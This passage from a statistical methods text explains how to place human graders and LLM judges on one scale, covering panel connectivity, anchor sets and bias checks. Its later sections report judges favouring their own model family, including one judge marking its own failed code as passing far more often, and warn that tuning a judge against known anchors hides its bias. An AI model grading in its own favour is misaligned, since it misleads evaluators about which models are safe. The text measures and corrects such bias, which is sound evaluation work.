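The eigenvalues come from graphs of teachers or occupations alone, so they are not on the same scale as $\mu_2$. The last row concerns a common shortcut, which assumes that an effect's precision depends only on its number of direct links. For teachers, this gave standard errors about 40 percent too small, because it ignored the uncertainty in the estimates for the colleagues they were linked to. The network was weak partly because few teachers changed schools. Comparing teachers at different schools requires such moves, which another year of data would not necessarily supply. Teachers at the same school can be compared without them, although those comparisons can still be noisy.

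A panel of experts and LLM judges can have the same structure, with graders sharing many responses within each group but few across the two groups. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa note that estimation error tends to average out when researchers compare the mean effects of two groups of firms. It does not average out if only a few scores connect the groups, because an error in one of those scores shifts the estimates for every grader in one group by the same amount.

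If the noise is independent and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every observation, the analyst can correct the estimated spread by subtracting $\sigma^2 \bar R/2$, with $\sigma^2$ estimated from the residuals. But human graders and LLM judges are unlikely to be equally noisy. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* offers a correction that allows each observation its own noise variance, which it estimates by comparing the observation with the prediction from a model fitted to all the others. On Italian wage data, this correction gave firms a substantially smaller role in wage differences than either the uncorrected method or the equal-noise correction did.

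The method fails for a score that is the only link between two parts of the panel. The other data cannot predict that score, and because its resistance is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero.

Noise can make graders' offsets look inconsistent across two kinds of response even if the graders have hardly changed. The Italian study had a similar problem when it estimated firm effects separately for younger and older workers. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.9 after correction for noise, but only 0.54 before it, which would have suggested that firms treated the two groups quite differently.

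A simpler check is to weaken the links deliberately and re-estimate. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa recommend this for wage data and reproduce an example in which economists estimated the correlation between worker and firm effects in three German regions, using 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the workers. The correlation was low or negative in the small samples and clearly positive in the full ones. For a grading panel, the analyst would start with the best-linked graders, remove a random fraction of the responses they have in common, refit the model and plot the spread of the offsets against the fraction removed. If the spread grows steadily as links are removed, the spread estimated from the full panel is probably too large as well.

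Correcting the spread does not make any individual offset more precise. A grader that appears unusually strict may only be poorly linked, so the analyst should check the standard error of its offset before acting on that offset.

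## Choosing which responses several graders should score

Every shared response costs at least one extra grading, so an organiser has to decide how many to pay for and which graders should share them. The resistance between two graders gives the precision of any plan in advance, and a simple count shows the best that any plan could achieve. The first score on a response only helps to find that response's value. Information about the graders comes from the scores after the first. If $N$ scores cover $R$ responses, there are $L = N - R$ of these extra scores. With $G$ graders, none of whom scores a response twice, the variance of an offset difference, averaged over all pairs of graders, cannot be lower than

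$$\bar V_{\min} = \frac{2(G-1)}{L}\,\sigma^2$$

Bailey and Cameron outline the reasoning and credit it to Kiefer. Solving for the response values first leaves a matrix with one row per grader. Its nonzero eigenvalues sum to $L$, and the average variance is $2\sigma^2$ times the average of their reciprocals. The average variance is smallest when these eigenvalues are all equal, which happens when the plan treats every pair of graders alike. Kiefer's proof covers plans with the same number of scores on every response, but the argument also works if the number varies.

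### Six ways to spend 120 scores

Suppose six graders can give 120 scores between them. The variances below follow from the resistance rule.

| Plan | Responses graded | Variance of an offset difference, in units of $\sigma^2$ | After one grader leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores everything | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Every pair shares 4 responses | 60 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Closed chain, in which neighbours share 10 responses | 60 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
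| Open chain, in which neighbours share 12 responses | 60 | 0.17 to 0.83 | The panel splits, unless the grader was at an end |
| Anchor set of 10 that everyone scores, plus 10 other responses each | 70 | 0.20 | 0.20, but 10 responses have no score |
| One grader scores everything and the others score 12 each | 60 | 0.17 to 0.33 | No change, unless the one who scored everything leaves, and then no two graders share a response |

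Having every grader score every response gives the most precise offsets, but it covers only 20 responses. The extra precision isn't worth the lost coverage if the evaluation has to measure a model's behaviour on many tasks.

The anchor set and the all-pairs plan both have the lowest possible variance for their number of extra scores. The anchor set's variance is slightly higher only because it uses ten more scores on new responses. The anchor set is easier to run and keeps its precision when graders leave, but all its links depend on the same ten responses, so an unrepresentative choice affects every comparison. The all-pairs plan spreads the links over 60 responses.

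An organiser does not need to schedule every pair of raters exactly. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, a study of clinical exams, recommends giving each examinee at least two raters and changing the combinations of raters several times during the exam.

A grader who scores everything has five times the workload of the others in this example, and the whole panel depends on that grader finishing. Dividing the job between two graders removes this risk. One of Bailey and Cameron's examples, translated to grading, has eight graders and twelve responses with two scores each. In the best plan, each grader shares one response with each of three others, and the average variance is $1.37\sigma^2$. If two central graders instead share one response with each of the other six, the average variance rises modestly to $1.60\sigma^2$, and the panel stays connected if either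 of them leaves.

When graders are linked in a chain, comparisons between them become less precise as the panel grows. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first. The graph is connected, but the estimated difference between two raters has an average variance of $16.7\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a rater's overall judgment of one sample. The same 396 judgments would have given about $1.5\sigma^2$ if each rater had shared each of the four samples with a different, randomly chosen rater.

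With links that weak, correcting scores can add more error than it removes. Correcting a score replaces the error from the grader's offset with the error in the estimated offset, which has a variance of roughly $\bar V/2$. In the music study's chain, this variance is $8.3\sigma^2$, so the correction would help only if the standard deviation of the raters' true offsets were more than about 2.9 times that of the noise.

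### How many links exams have needed

An incomplete plan can require far fewer ratings than a complete one. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes an essay exam in which 12 judges each score three essays by each of 32 examinees, for 1,152 ratings. A linked network needs only 180 ratings, and a minimal plan needs 96, one per essay. Winsteps warns that the minimal plan has low precision. No two judges score the same essay under that plan, so its links also depend on the assumption that no examinee is unusually good at a particular essay type.

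*A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) compared complete plans, nested plans and "spiral" plans, which rotate raters across examinees. As expected, the complete plan was the most accurate. Nested plans gave biased estimates for examinees who had the most extreme raters, but the spiral plans were surprisingly robust.

When most examinees in an exam have only one rater, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters score the same linking set. This plan gave the smallest standard errors of those they compared. The result fits the theory, since a shared linking set connects every pair of raters in the same way.

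DeMars and colleagues also found that, when every examinee had two raters, the standard errors were slightly larger if a rater shared one examinee with each of many partners than if the rater shared many examinees with just two. The additive model predicts the opposite. In the table above, sharing with every other grader gives a variance of 0.17, while the closed chain averages 0.23. One possible explanation is that the standard errors Facets prints may not reflect weak links, since they do not change even when a panel is disconnected. The differences were small, and they are not a good reason to put a large panel in a chain.

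Several studies have tested how many anchors each rater needs. In Myford and Wolfe's *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (2000), all the raters in a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. Myford and Wolfe then analysed the ratings with different subsets of the tapes, and every subset was enough to put all the raters on one scale. Wind and Jones simulated large, sparse rating networks in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (2018). They found that the estimates for examinees and tasks hardly depended on the size of the linking set. The estimates for raters were more sensitive to it, though still fairly robust. With three, six or eight linking performances per rater, the estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher.

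Correlations like these can mislead because they are high whenever the examinees differ a lot, even if the corrections for rater severity are unreliable. In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test by correlating the corrections themselves. Their data came from an exam in which 113 medical students each performed twelve clinical tasks before one of eight groups of examiners. To link the groups, 73 examiners also each scored four filmed performances. Yeates and colleagues then deleted some of the video scores and repeated the analysis.

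| Videos per examiner | Median correlation with the corrections from all four videos | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.91 |

Even these figures overstate the agreement, because each smaller set is part of the full set. Corrections from two separate pairs of videos correlated at only 0.41, 0.58 or 0.62, depending on the pairs. Applying the usual formula for doubling the length of a test to the median of 0.58 gives an expected correlation of about 0.73 between corrections from two separate sets of four videos. Four videos per examiner were enough to connect the groups, but they left a lot of uncertainty about how much to correct each student's score.

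Yeates and colleagues also simulated examiners dropping out of the video scoring. Reducing participation from 76 to 60 percent of examiners barely changed the corrections, with a median correlation of 0.95. At 50 percent, the result depended heavily on which examiners dropped out, with correlations ranging from 0.29 to 0.93 across five random selections of examiners and a median of 0.78.

The required number of links also depends on how sparse the grading is. In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) simulated two tests that had different examinees but shared some raters and tasks. An AI evaluation run twice on different models has the same structure. Uto counted the new test as accurately linked if its error was about as low as it would have been with the same distribution of examinees, raters and tasks in both tests. Linacre had recommended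 at least five common raters and five common tasks, without giving a basis for the numbers.

| Examinees | Raters | Raters per performance | Common raters plus common tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | About 6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 12 |

Linacre's rule is too strict for small tests and too lenient for the largest and sparsest one. These totals count common raters and tasks, not shared responses. A common rater in Uto's design scores many performances in each test, so twelve common raters and tasks involve far more grading than twelve anchor responses.

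### Using an LLM judge to link human graders

An LLM judge can score every response cheaply, which makes it a tempting choice for the grader who scores everything. Suppose three humans, H1, H2 and H3, score 100 different responses each, and a judge scores all 300. H1 and H2 share nothing with each other, but each shares 100 responses with the judge. The variance of the estimated difference between them is

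$$\left(\frac{2}{100} + \frac{2}{100}\right)\sigma^2 = 0.04\,\sigma^2$$

Without the judge, the organiser could have all three humans score 20 further responses as an anchor set. This would take 60 more human gradings and give a variance of $2\sigma^2/20 = 0.10\sigma^2$. On these numbers, using the judge takes less human grading and is more precise.

However, the variance covers only random noise. The estimate through the judge is

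$$\hat b_{H1} - \hat b_{H2} = (\bar s_{H1} - \bar s_{J,1}) - (\bar s_{H2} - \bar s_{J,2})$$

where $\bar s_{H1}$ is H1's average score and $\bar s_{J,1}$ is the judge's average score on the same responses. The judge's offset cancels only if it is the same for both sets of responses. If the judge is 0.5 points kinder to H1's set, H1 appears 0.5 points stricter than H2 when the two are equally strict. The correction then raises every response that H1 graded by 0.5 points relative to H2's. If H1 graded model A, H2 graded model B and higher scores mean safer, model A gains half a point that it has not earned. Grading 1,000 responses each instead of 100 would reduce the noise but not this error.

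Randomly assigning responses to the humans would make the judge unlikely to score one human's set more leniently than the other's. Panels that divide the work by expertise cannot assign responses randomly. If H1 is a chemist and H2 a virologist, the judge may well score one subject more leniently than the other.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected squared error is $0.04 + 0.5^2 = 0.29$ through the judge and 0.10 with the anchor set. The two methods are equally accurate when the judge's leniency differs by about 0.25 points between the sets. If it differs by more, 20 shared human gradings are more accurate than 100 links through the judge.

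Putting all the scores into one fit still leaves about 0.36 points of the judge's 0.5-point error. Least squares weights the two routes by their apparent precision, which here means 71 percent for the judge and 29 percent for the anchor set. It is safer to estimate the differences between the humans from the anchor set alone and then compare them with the estimates through the judge. This comparison is only a rough check. With 20 anchors, the gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so the check would often miss a 0.5-point error.

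Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, show this kind of error in real ratings. They used 1,805 school essays, each scored by about four of 38 crowdworkers. They split the data into two groups with no raters or essays in common, and trained an automated scorer on the first group. The scorer's predictions for the second group's essays were the only link between the groups. For comparison, they also linked the groups through five or ten shared examinees.

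The automated link worked well overall, estimating rater severity more accurately than a link through ten shared examinees did in five of the eight conditions tested. But in a condition where the second group's writers were much weaker, the scorer overrated their essays, putting their average ability at −0.37 instead of −0.71. This made the lenient raters who had graded those essays look stricter than they were, with an estimated average severity of −0.59 instead of −1.01. In that condition, the error in rater severity was 0.42 with the automated link and 0.31 with ten shared examinees.

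In *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that two human scores per response linked the raters better than one human score and one from an automated engine. The engine's scores did not provide adequate links.

An LLM judge differs from both of these scoring systems, so neither study shows how large the judge's error would be on a particular safety evaluation. That uncertainty is the main reason to pay for a small human anchor set, which lets the organiser compare human graders without relying on how the judge treats different kinds of responses.

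### How many anchor responses to use

If the noise in each score is 1 point and every grader scores the same 32 anchors, the estimated difference between two graders' offsets has a 95 percent margin of error of about half a point. Halving that margin takes 128 anchors. An organiser can estimate the noise from a small pilot and then choose the number of anchors.

Anchor sets for LLM judges often have to be large enough to estimate a slope as well as an offset. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a separate slope and offset for each rubric to bring judges' scores closer to human ones. With fewer than about 40 human-scored items, the 95 percent interval for the improvement included zero. But in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), statistical corrections fitted to between 20 and 320 human-scored items consistently beat the judges' raw scores. Those results are averages over several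 judges, so a small anchor set could still make a particular judge's scores worse.

Choosing anchors carefully can partly make up for having few of them. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compared random anchors with a set optimised to bring the distribution of judges' scores close to that of human scores. The optimised set did better, especially when it was small, but the two were nearly equal at 128 anchors. The team chose 32 as a compromise between noise and labelling cost.

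### Which responses make good anchors

Studies disagree about how good the shared responses should be. Casabianca and colleagues recommend a large set that covers the full range of scores. Myford and Wolfe got the most stable links from high-scoring tapes and the least stable from low-scoring ones. Wind and Jones (2018), in *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks*, found no systematic loss of precision when the range of anchor scores differed from that of ordinary scores.

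Responses that vary widely in quality are still the safer choice for a panel that includes LLM judges, because some of these judges may stretch or compress the scale. Myford and Wolfe's results suggest including strong responses, but few should be so strong that even severe graders give them the top score, because those scores don't show differences in leniency.

Extremes cause a similar problem in pairwise evaluations, where the anchor is often a model that every other model is compared with. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 anchors on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. The best and worst models made poor anchors. An anchor that wins nearly every comparison, for example, provides little information about which of the losing models is better. The choice of anchor affected the results about as much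 as the choice of judge.

Anchors should also have roughly the same mix of task types and tested models as the rest of the evaluation. Suppose H1 scores refusals 1 point higher than H2 does and scores everything else the same. If half the anchors are refusals, H1 will score the anchors 0.5 points higher on average. If only a tenth of the other responses are refusals, H1 will score those only 0.1 points higher on average, so a correction based on the anchors will be 0.4 points too large. The anchors should include responses from every tested model for the same reason, since a judge may give higher scores to models from its own developer.

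The responses that several graders score can include ones that are awkward to grade. Myford and Wolfe found that speakers whose performance varied across questions provided fairly stable links, while more consistent speakers tended to provide less stable ones.

The anchors should stay secret from anyone who tunes a judge. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until its scores match the human scores on the anchors, the judge's measured offset on the anchors will shrink, but its offset on other responses may not change. A published set, such as the 32 conversations, is convenient for research but carries this risk, so a safety evaluation should use its own private anchors.

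Human graders should receive the anchors unmarked among their other responses, so that they do not score the anchors with special care. Some anchors should come early, because a grader who leaves before reaching any has no link to the rest of the panel.

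## Checking that human graders and LLM judges fit one scale

Once the human graders and LLM judges on a panel are connected, the additive model gives each of them an offset, even a judge that is 2 points more lenient than the experts on one kind of response and 2 points stricter on another. That judge's offset may come out near zero, which is wrong for both kinds. An offset is useful only if the grader's relative leniency varies little between kinds of response, and the analyst can check this in the shared responses.

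### Comparing the gap across groups

On the shared responses, the average of the judge's score minus the human's estimates how much more lenient the judge is. The check is to calculate this gap separately for each task type, tested model and quality level, and see whether the gaps differ by more than their errors would explain. If group $k$ has $n_k$ shared responses, an average difference of $\bar d_k$ and a standard deviation of $s_k$ among the differences, the comparison between two groups is

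$$z = \frac{\bar d_1 - \bar d_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

For example, suppose an expert and a judge both score the same 120 responses, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The differences between their scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

| Split by | Group | Shared responses | Judge minus expert | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Chemistry | 60 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
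| | Cybersecurity | 60 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Tested model | A | 60 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| | B | 60 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Quality | Lower half | 60 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| | Upper half | 60 | 1.3 | 0.18 |

The judge is 1.5 points more lenient than the human graders overall. The gap between judge and humans differs by 0.2 points between the two task types and by 0.4 between the two quality levels. Each difference has a standard error of 0.26, so neither is clear. The gap differs by one point between the two models, which is almost four standard errors. Subtracting 1.5 from all the judge's scores would leave model B half a point too high and model A half a point too low.

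An analyst who makes three comparisons should use a cutoff of about 2.4 standard errors instead of the usual 2, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. The splits can also overlap. If most of model B's shared responses were about chemistry, a difference between subjects would look like a difference between models. Regressing the differences on task type, model and quality together separates the effects, as long as the groups don't coincide completely.

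With two equal groups, the difference between the gaps has twice the standard error of the overall gap, so this check needs four times as many shared responses as estimating the offset to the same precision. At this noise level, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point interaction requires about 32 shared responses per group, and a half-point interaction requires about 126. With 20 per group, an analyst who finds no difference still can't rule out an interaction of 0.9 points. An interaction that size would hardly matter if one model led by 3 points, but it could reverse a half-point lead.

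### Splitting by quality

If the analyst splits the responses by quality using the human's score and then subtracts that same score from the judge's, noise alone will make the judge look more lenient on poor responses and stricter on good ones. A response that the human scored high is more likely than average to have had its score raised by noise, and the judge's score doesn't include that noise. If the responses' true values have a variance of 4 and the noise in the human's scores has a variance of 1, the judge's score minus the human's falls by an average of 0.2 points for each additional point of the human's score, even if both graders follow the additive model exactly.

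A second human score solves the problem, because the analyst can sort the responses by one human's score and measure the judge's gap from the other's. Sunkavalli did this with English school essays that each had scores from two trained raters. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges became stricter relative to the humans as the essays improved. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. The Brazilian exam essays had only one human score each. On a 1,000-point scale, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of these essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth, but Sunkavalli warns that some of this difference comes from the sorting.

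If the gap really does change with quality, the judge needs a slope as well as an offset.

### Offsets that correlations miss

Developers often justify an LLM judge by its correlation with human scores. But correlation can't reveal an offset, because adding 100 points to every score the judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged. In Sunkavalli's study of 2,377 essays, the 12 judges' offsets on the 977 Brazilian essays spanned 219 points, yet their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the humans did and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, but their correlations were 0.50 and 0.53.

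Nor does a judge's family predict its offset. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so changes in how the platform ran them may account for part of the shifts. Either way, the shifts support counting each version as a separate grader.

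Sunkavalli then used some of the human-scored essays as anchors to estimate each judge's offset, and tested the corrected scores on other essays.

| Anchor essays | Correction | Typical error against the human score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 191 points |
| 10 | Offset | 167 |
| 30 | Offset | 162 |
| 100 | Offset | 160 |
| 100 | Offset and slope | 154 |

Going from 30 anchors to 100 reduced the error by only 2 points. The slope may have helped a little more, but its apparent benefit could have been due to chance. A more flexible correction that matched the whole distribution of scores had an error of 178 points, which was worse than a plain offset.

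Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the human scores, and the rest from disagreement specific to particular judges. Sunkavalli split the variance in the judges' scores into components. The differences between the judges' averages had a standard deviation of about 64 points, and their disagreements about individual essays, after adjusting for those averages, had a standard deviation of about 59. Judges' tendency to be more lenient on some essay topics than on others had a standard deviation of only about 16.

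Topic made little difference to the judges' offsets, but each judge also scored individual essays higher or lower than its offset alone would explain. The additive model treats these deviations as noise. They average out over many shared responses, but not over repeated runs of the same judge on the same essay. By these figures, the noise in a judge's score has a standard deviation of 73 points for a single run, and averaging more runs could not bring it below 59. Money for repeated runs would usually be better spent on more shared responses.

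The leftover disagreement matters most near a threshold. Amazon's Nova Lite put 57 percent of the essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600, according to the human scores. After an offset correction based on 100 anchors, it still put 26 percent on the wrong side.

An offset may not carry over to another rubric either. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same essays changed some judges' offsets by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. An evaluation team therefore has to measure the offset with the rubric it will use.

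### A human scale and an LLM scale for hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested whether LLMs and humans fit one scale when they rate hate speech. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items. The items run from mild to extreme, starting with the comment's sentiment and whether it is respectful, and ending with whether it dehumanises people or calls for violence or genocide. The model is the many-facet Rasch model:

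$$\ln\frac{P(\text{category } k)}{P(\text{category } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is for a comment to get a high rating on item $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for category $k$. A higher rating means a more hateful comment, so a rater with low severity readily calls comments hateful.

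Sachdeva and Boudol fitted this model in two ways to ratings from nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. For the human-anchored scale, they fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, and estimated only the LLMs' severities and the thresholds. They estimated the severities from an anchor set of 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human.

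They estimated the LLM-only scale entirely from the LLMs' ratings of 5,990 comments. The comments' scores on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.916 with their scores on the human scale. The milder items had similar spacing on both scales, but the three most extreme ones (dehumanisation, violence and genocide) were much further apart on the LLM scale. A comment had to be considerably worse before the LLMs gave it a high rating on those items.

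A rank correlation of 0.916 is high, but it covers the whole range of comments. A safety evaluation often depends on the worst few responses, and the LLMs and humans differed most at that end of the scale.

Sachdeva and Boudol also tested for interactions by adding a term for each combination of LLM and item. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about nine, even at the loosest significance level they marked. All nine LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their severities predicted, and most were more reluctant than predicted on the three extreme items. Using a single severity for each LLM would therefore correct too little on the general label and too much on the extreme items.

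The LLMs' severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of LLM and target group, 82 had significant interactions. All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the statistical model predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. If one human grader had received mostly comments about Muslims and another mostly comments about gay people, linking them through an LLM judge would have distorted the comparison between the two graders.

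### Fitting humans and judges separately

In the hate-speech study, the two scales at least put the comments in nearly the same order. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found much weaker agreement about news summaries. They had 17 open-weight LLMs rate 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, as three experts and five crowdworkers had already done. They then fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the human and LLM ratings.

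The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Random error explains little of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Cong and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.86 for the humans and 0.95 for the LLMs, and the standard correction for unreliability raises the correlation only to about 0.41. Adjusting the offset or slope cannot remove this disagreement, because neither changes the correlation.

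The choice of graders made more difference. Restricting the panel to the three experts and the seven LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters raised the rank correlation to 0.69. The largest LLM on the panel had 14 billion parameters, so judges based on today's leading models may well agree more closely with experts.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary fell from the fitted model's predictions. Large deviations mark the cases that are hard to grade consistently, and these were mostly different for humans and LLMs. On consistency with the source, 75 percent of the cases were hard for the LLMs and 51 percent for the humans. On coherence, the figures were 35 and 57 percent. The mismatch remained when they put all the graders into one model and when they used the experts and larger LLMs. LLM judges can therefore agree closely with each other on cases that divide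 human experts, so an analyst can't use the judges' agreement to decide which responses need a human check.

### Judges that favour their own model family

In a safety evaluation, the most important split to check is by tested model, because the same companies often supply both the models and the judges. It is hard to measure whether a judge favours its own model, because a high score could also mean that the model is good or that the judge is lenient with everyone.

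Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how a natural-looking measure goes wrong. They had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of responses from the same families, giving 9,312 judgments. A judge's average support for a family is

$$P(j, c) = 0.5 + m_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $m_c$ is the strength of family $c$ and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the interaction between judge $j$ and family $c$. Each set of terms adds up to zero across the four families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its average support for the other three gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(m_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which includes the family's strength. Comparing how the four judges treat family $f$ gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which is the interaction alone.

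Qwen favoured itself by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all on the first measure, but each favoured itself by 7.6 points on the second. The first measure had exaggerated Qwen's bias because Qwen's responses were the strongest, and hidden Yi's because Yi's were the weakest. The second measure ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. It might still have reflected real quality that only the same-family judge detected, so Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons, which barely changed the estimated preference.

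A judge's scores can also hide its self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then graded all eight answers to each question. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But on a scale from 0 to 5, the judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 0.75 points below the other judges' average to 0.67 above it. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest figure, even though it ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the others did. Terra is probably a strict judge that is less strict with itself. Its score for its own answer includes both its offset and its self-preference, while a constant offset doesn't affect its ranking.

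Hiding the models' names does not remove the preference. The names were hidden in the main experiment, and revealing them reduced the preference slightly. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' gradings, so their results show how the judges differ from one another but not which of them is right.

An analyst can find the interaction in scores by first subtracting each judge's average leniency. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) does this for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against pass-or-fail criteria, using the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. After the subtraction, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed no self-preference, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2 points.

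Some of Gemma 3 4B's 10.9 points may come from its slope. Six other judges also overrated it, by 3 to 5 points, and underrated GPT-5 by 3 to 8. Judges that compress the scale would produce this pattern if Gemma 3 4B was one of the weakest models and GPT-5 one of the strongest. However, the reference vote included a judge from each family, which Pombal and colleagues say makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

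They also found self-preference on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. A precise rubric therefore doesn't rule out an interaction.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate the offset, slope and preference together. Leaving out a term for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness, their model is

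$$s_{jr} = b_j + \beta_j h_r + \gamma_j\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}] + \text{noise}$$

where $h_r$ is the average human score for the response, $\beta_j$ is the judge's slope, and each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The second bracket covers only the family's other models. With nine judges and 5,364 responses, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B was harder on its own responses. The effects were only around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, but a gap of that size can decide the order of two strong models.

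This method depends on the quality of the human scores. If they are noisy, the regression underestimates how much quality matters, so a judge whose own model is better than average will seem to favour it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also point out that if judges like long answers more than humans do, the estimate of self-preference will be wrong for models whose answers are unusually long or short.

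*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, however, found no self-preference in any of three model families. It compared judges with human scores for answers from three models, then subtracted the human preference between the answers and the preference of judges from other families. The remaining estimates were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations. Because self-preference varies so much between judges, an evaluation team has to measure it for its own judge and can't assume that it is absent or subtract a standard amount.

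### How self-preference corrupts a link

Suppose that J1, in the earlier panel for models A and B, comes from model B's developer. The auditor has J1 score all three of model A's responses, R1, R2 and R3, and it gives them 7, 9 and 8. H1 gave them 4, 6 and 5, so J1 is exactly 3 points more lenient each time. J1's average for model B is 8, which becomes 5 on H1's scale. Model A's average on that scale is also 5, so the two models tie.

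Now suppose J1 adds a point to model B's responses because they come from its own family. Without that point, model B would average 4 on H1's scale, and model A would be better by 1. We can't detect this error from the data, because the graph is connected, the gap between J1 and H1 is the same on every shared response, and the additive model fits all fifteen scores exactly. Adding more of model A's responses to the link would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

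Drawing J1 as two graders, one for model A's responses and one for model B's, shows why. The first belongs to the experts' component and the second to the other judge's, and no line joins them. The panel was therefore connected only by the assumption that J1 treats both models alike. An analyst can run the same check for any suspected interaction by splitting the grader's point by kind of response and repeating the component search. If the graph separates into unconnected components, the result depends entirely on the interaction being absent.

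The auditor can fix this by having a human also score some of model B's responses. If H1 gives R4, R5 and R6 scores of 5, 3 and 4, J1's gap is 4 points on model B and 3 on model A, and the auditor can correct each model's scores by the gap for that model. With the usual 1 point of noise, three responses per model are far too few to establish that the gaps differ by 1 point, so a real evaluation would need the larger numbers given earlier.

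Using one average correction for both models would remove only part of the error. If J1 favours model B by $g$ points and a fraction $p$ of the anchors come from model B, the average gap is too large by $pg$. When J1 is the only grader used for model B, the corrected scores are still too high by

$$g - pg = (1 - p)\,g$$

With half the anchors from each model, half the bias remains.

A simpler precaution is to not have judges grade models from their own family. This removes the most likely interaction but can also remove links, so the analyst should repeat the component search afterwards. Using judges from several families can also reduce the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five judges from different families showed less self-preference than its members, but still showed some. Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two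 candidates gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons.

### Whose scale to use

An analyst with both human and LLM scores can set the scale using the human scores and then fit the LLM judges to it, pool all the graders in one model, or report separate human and LLM scales.

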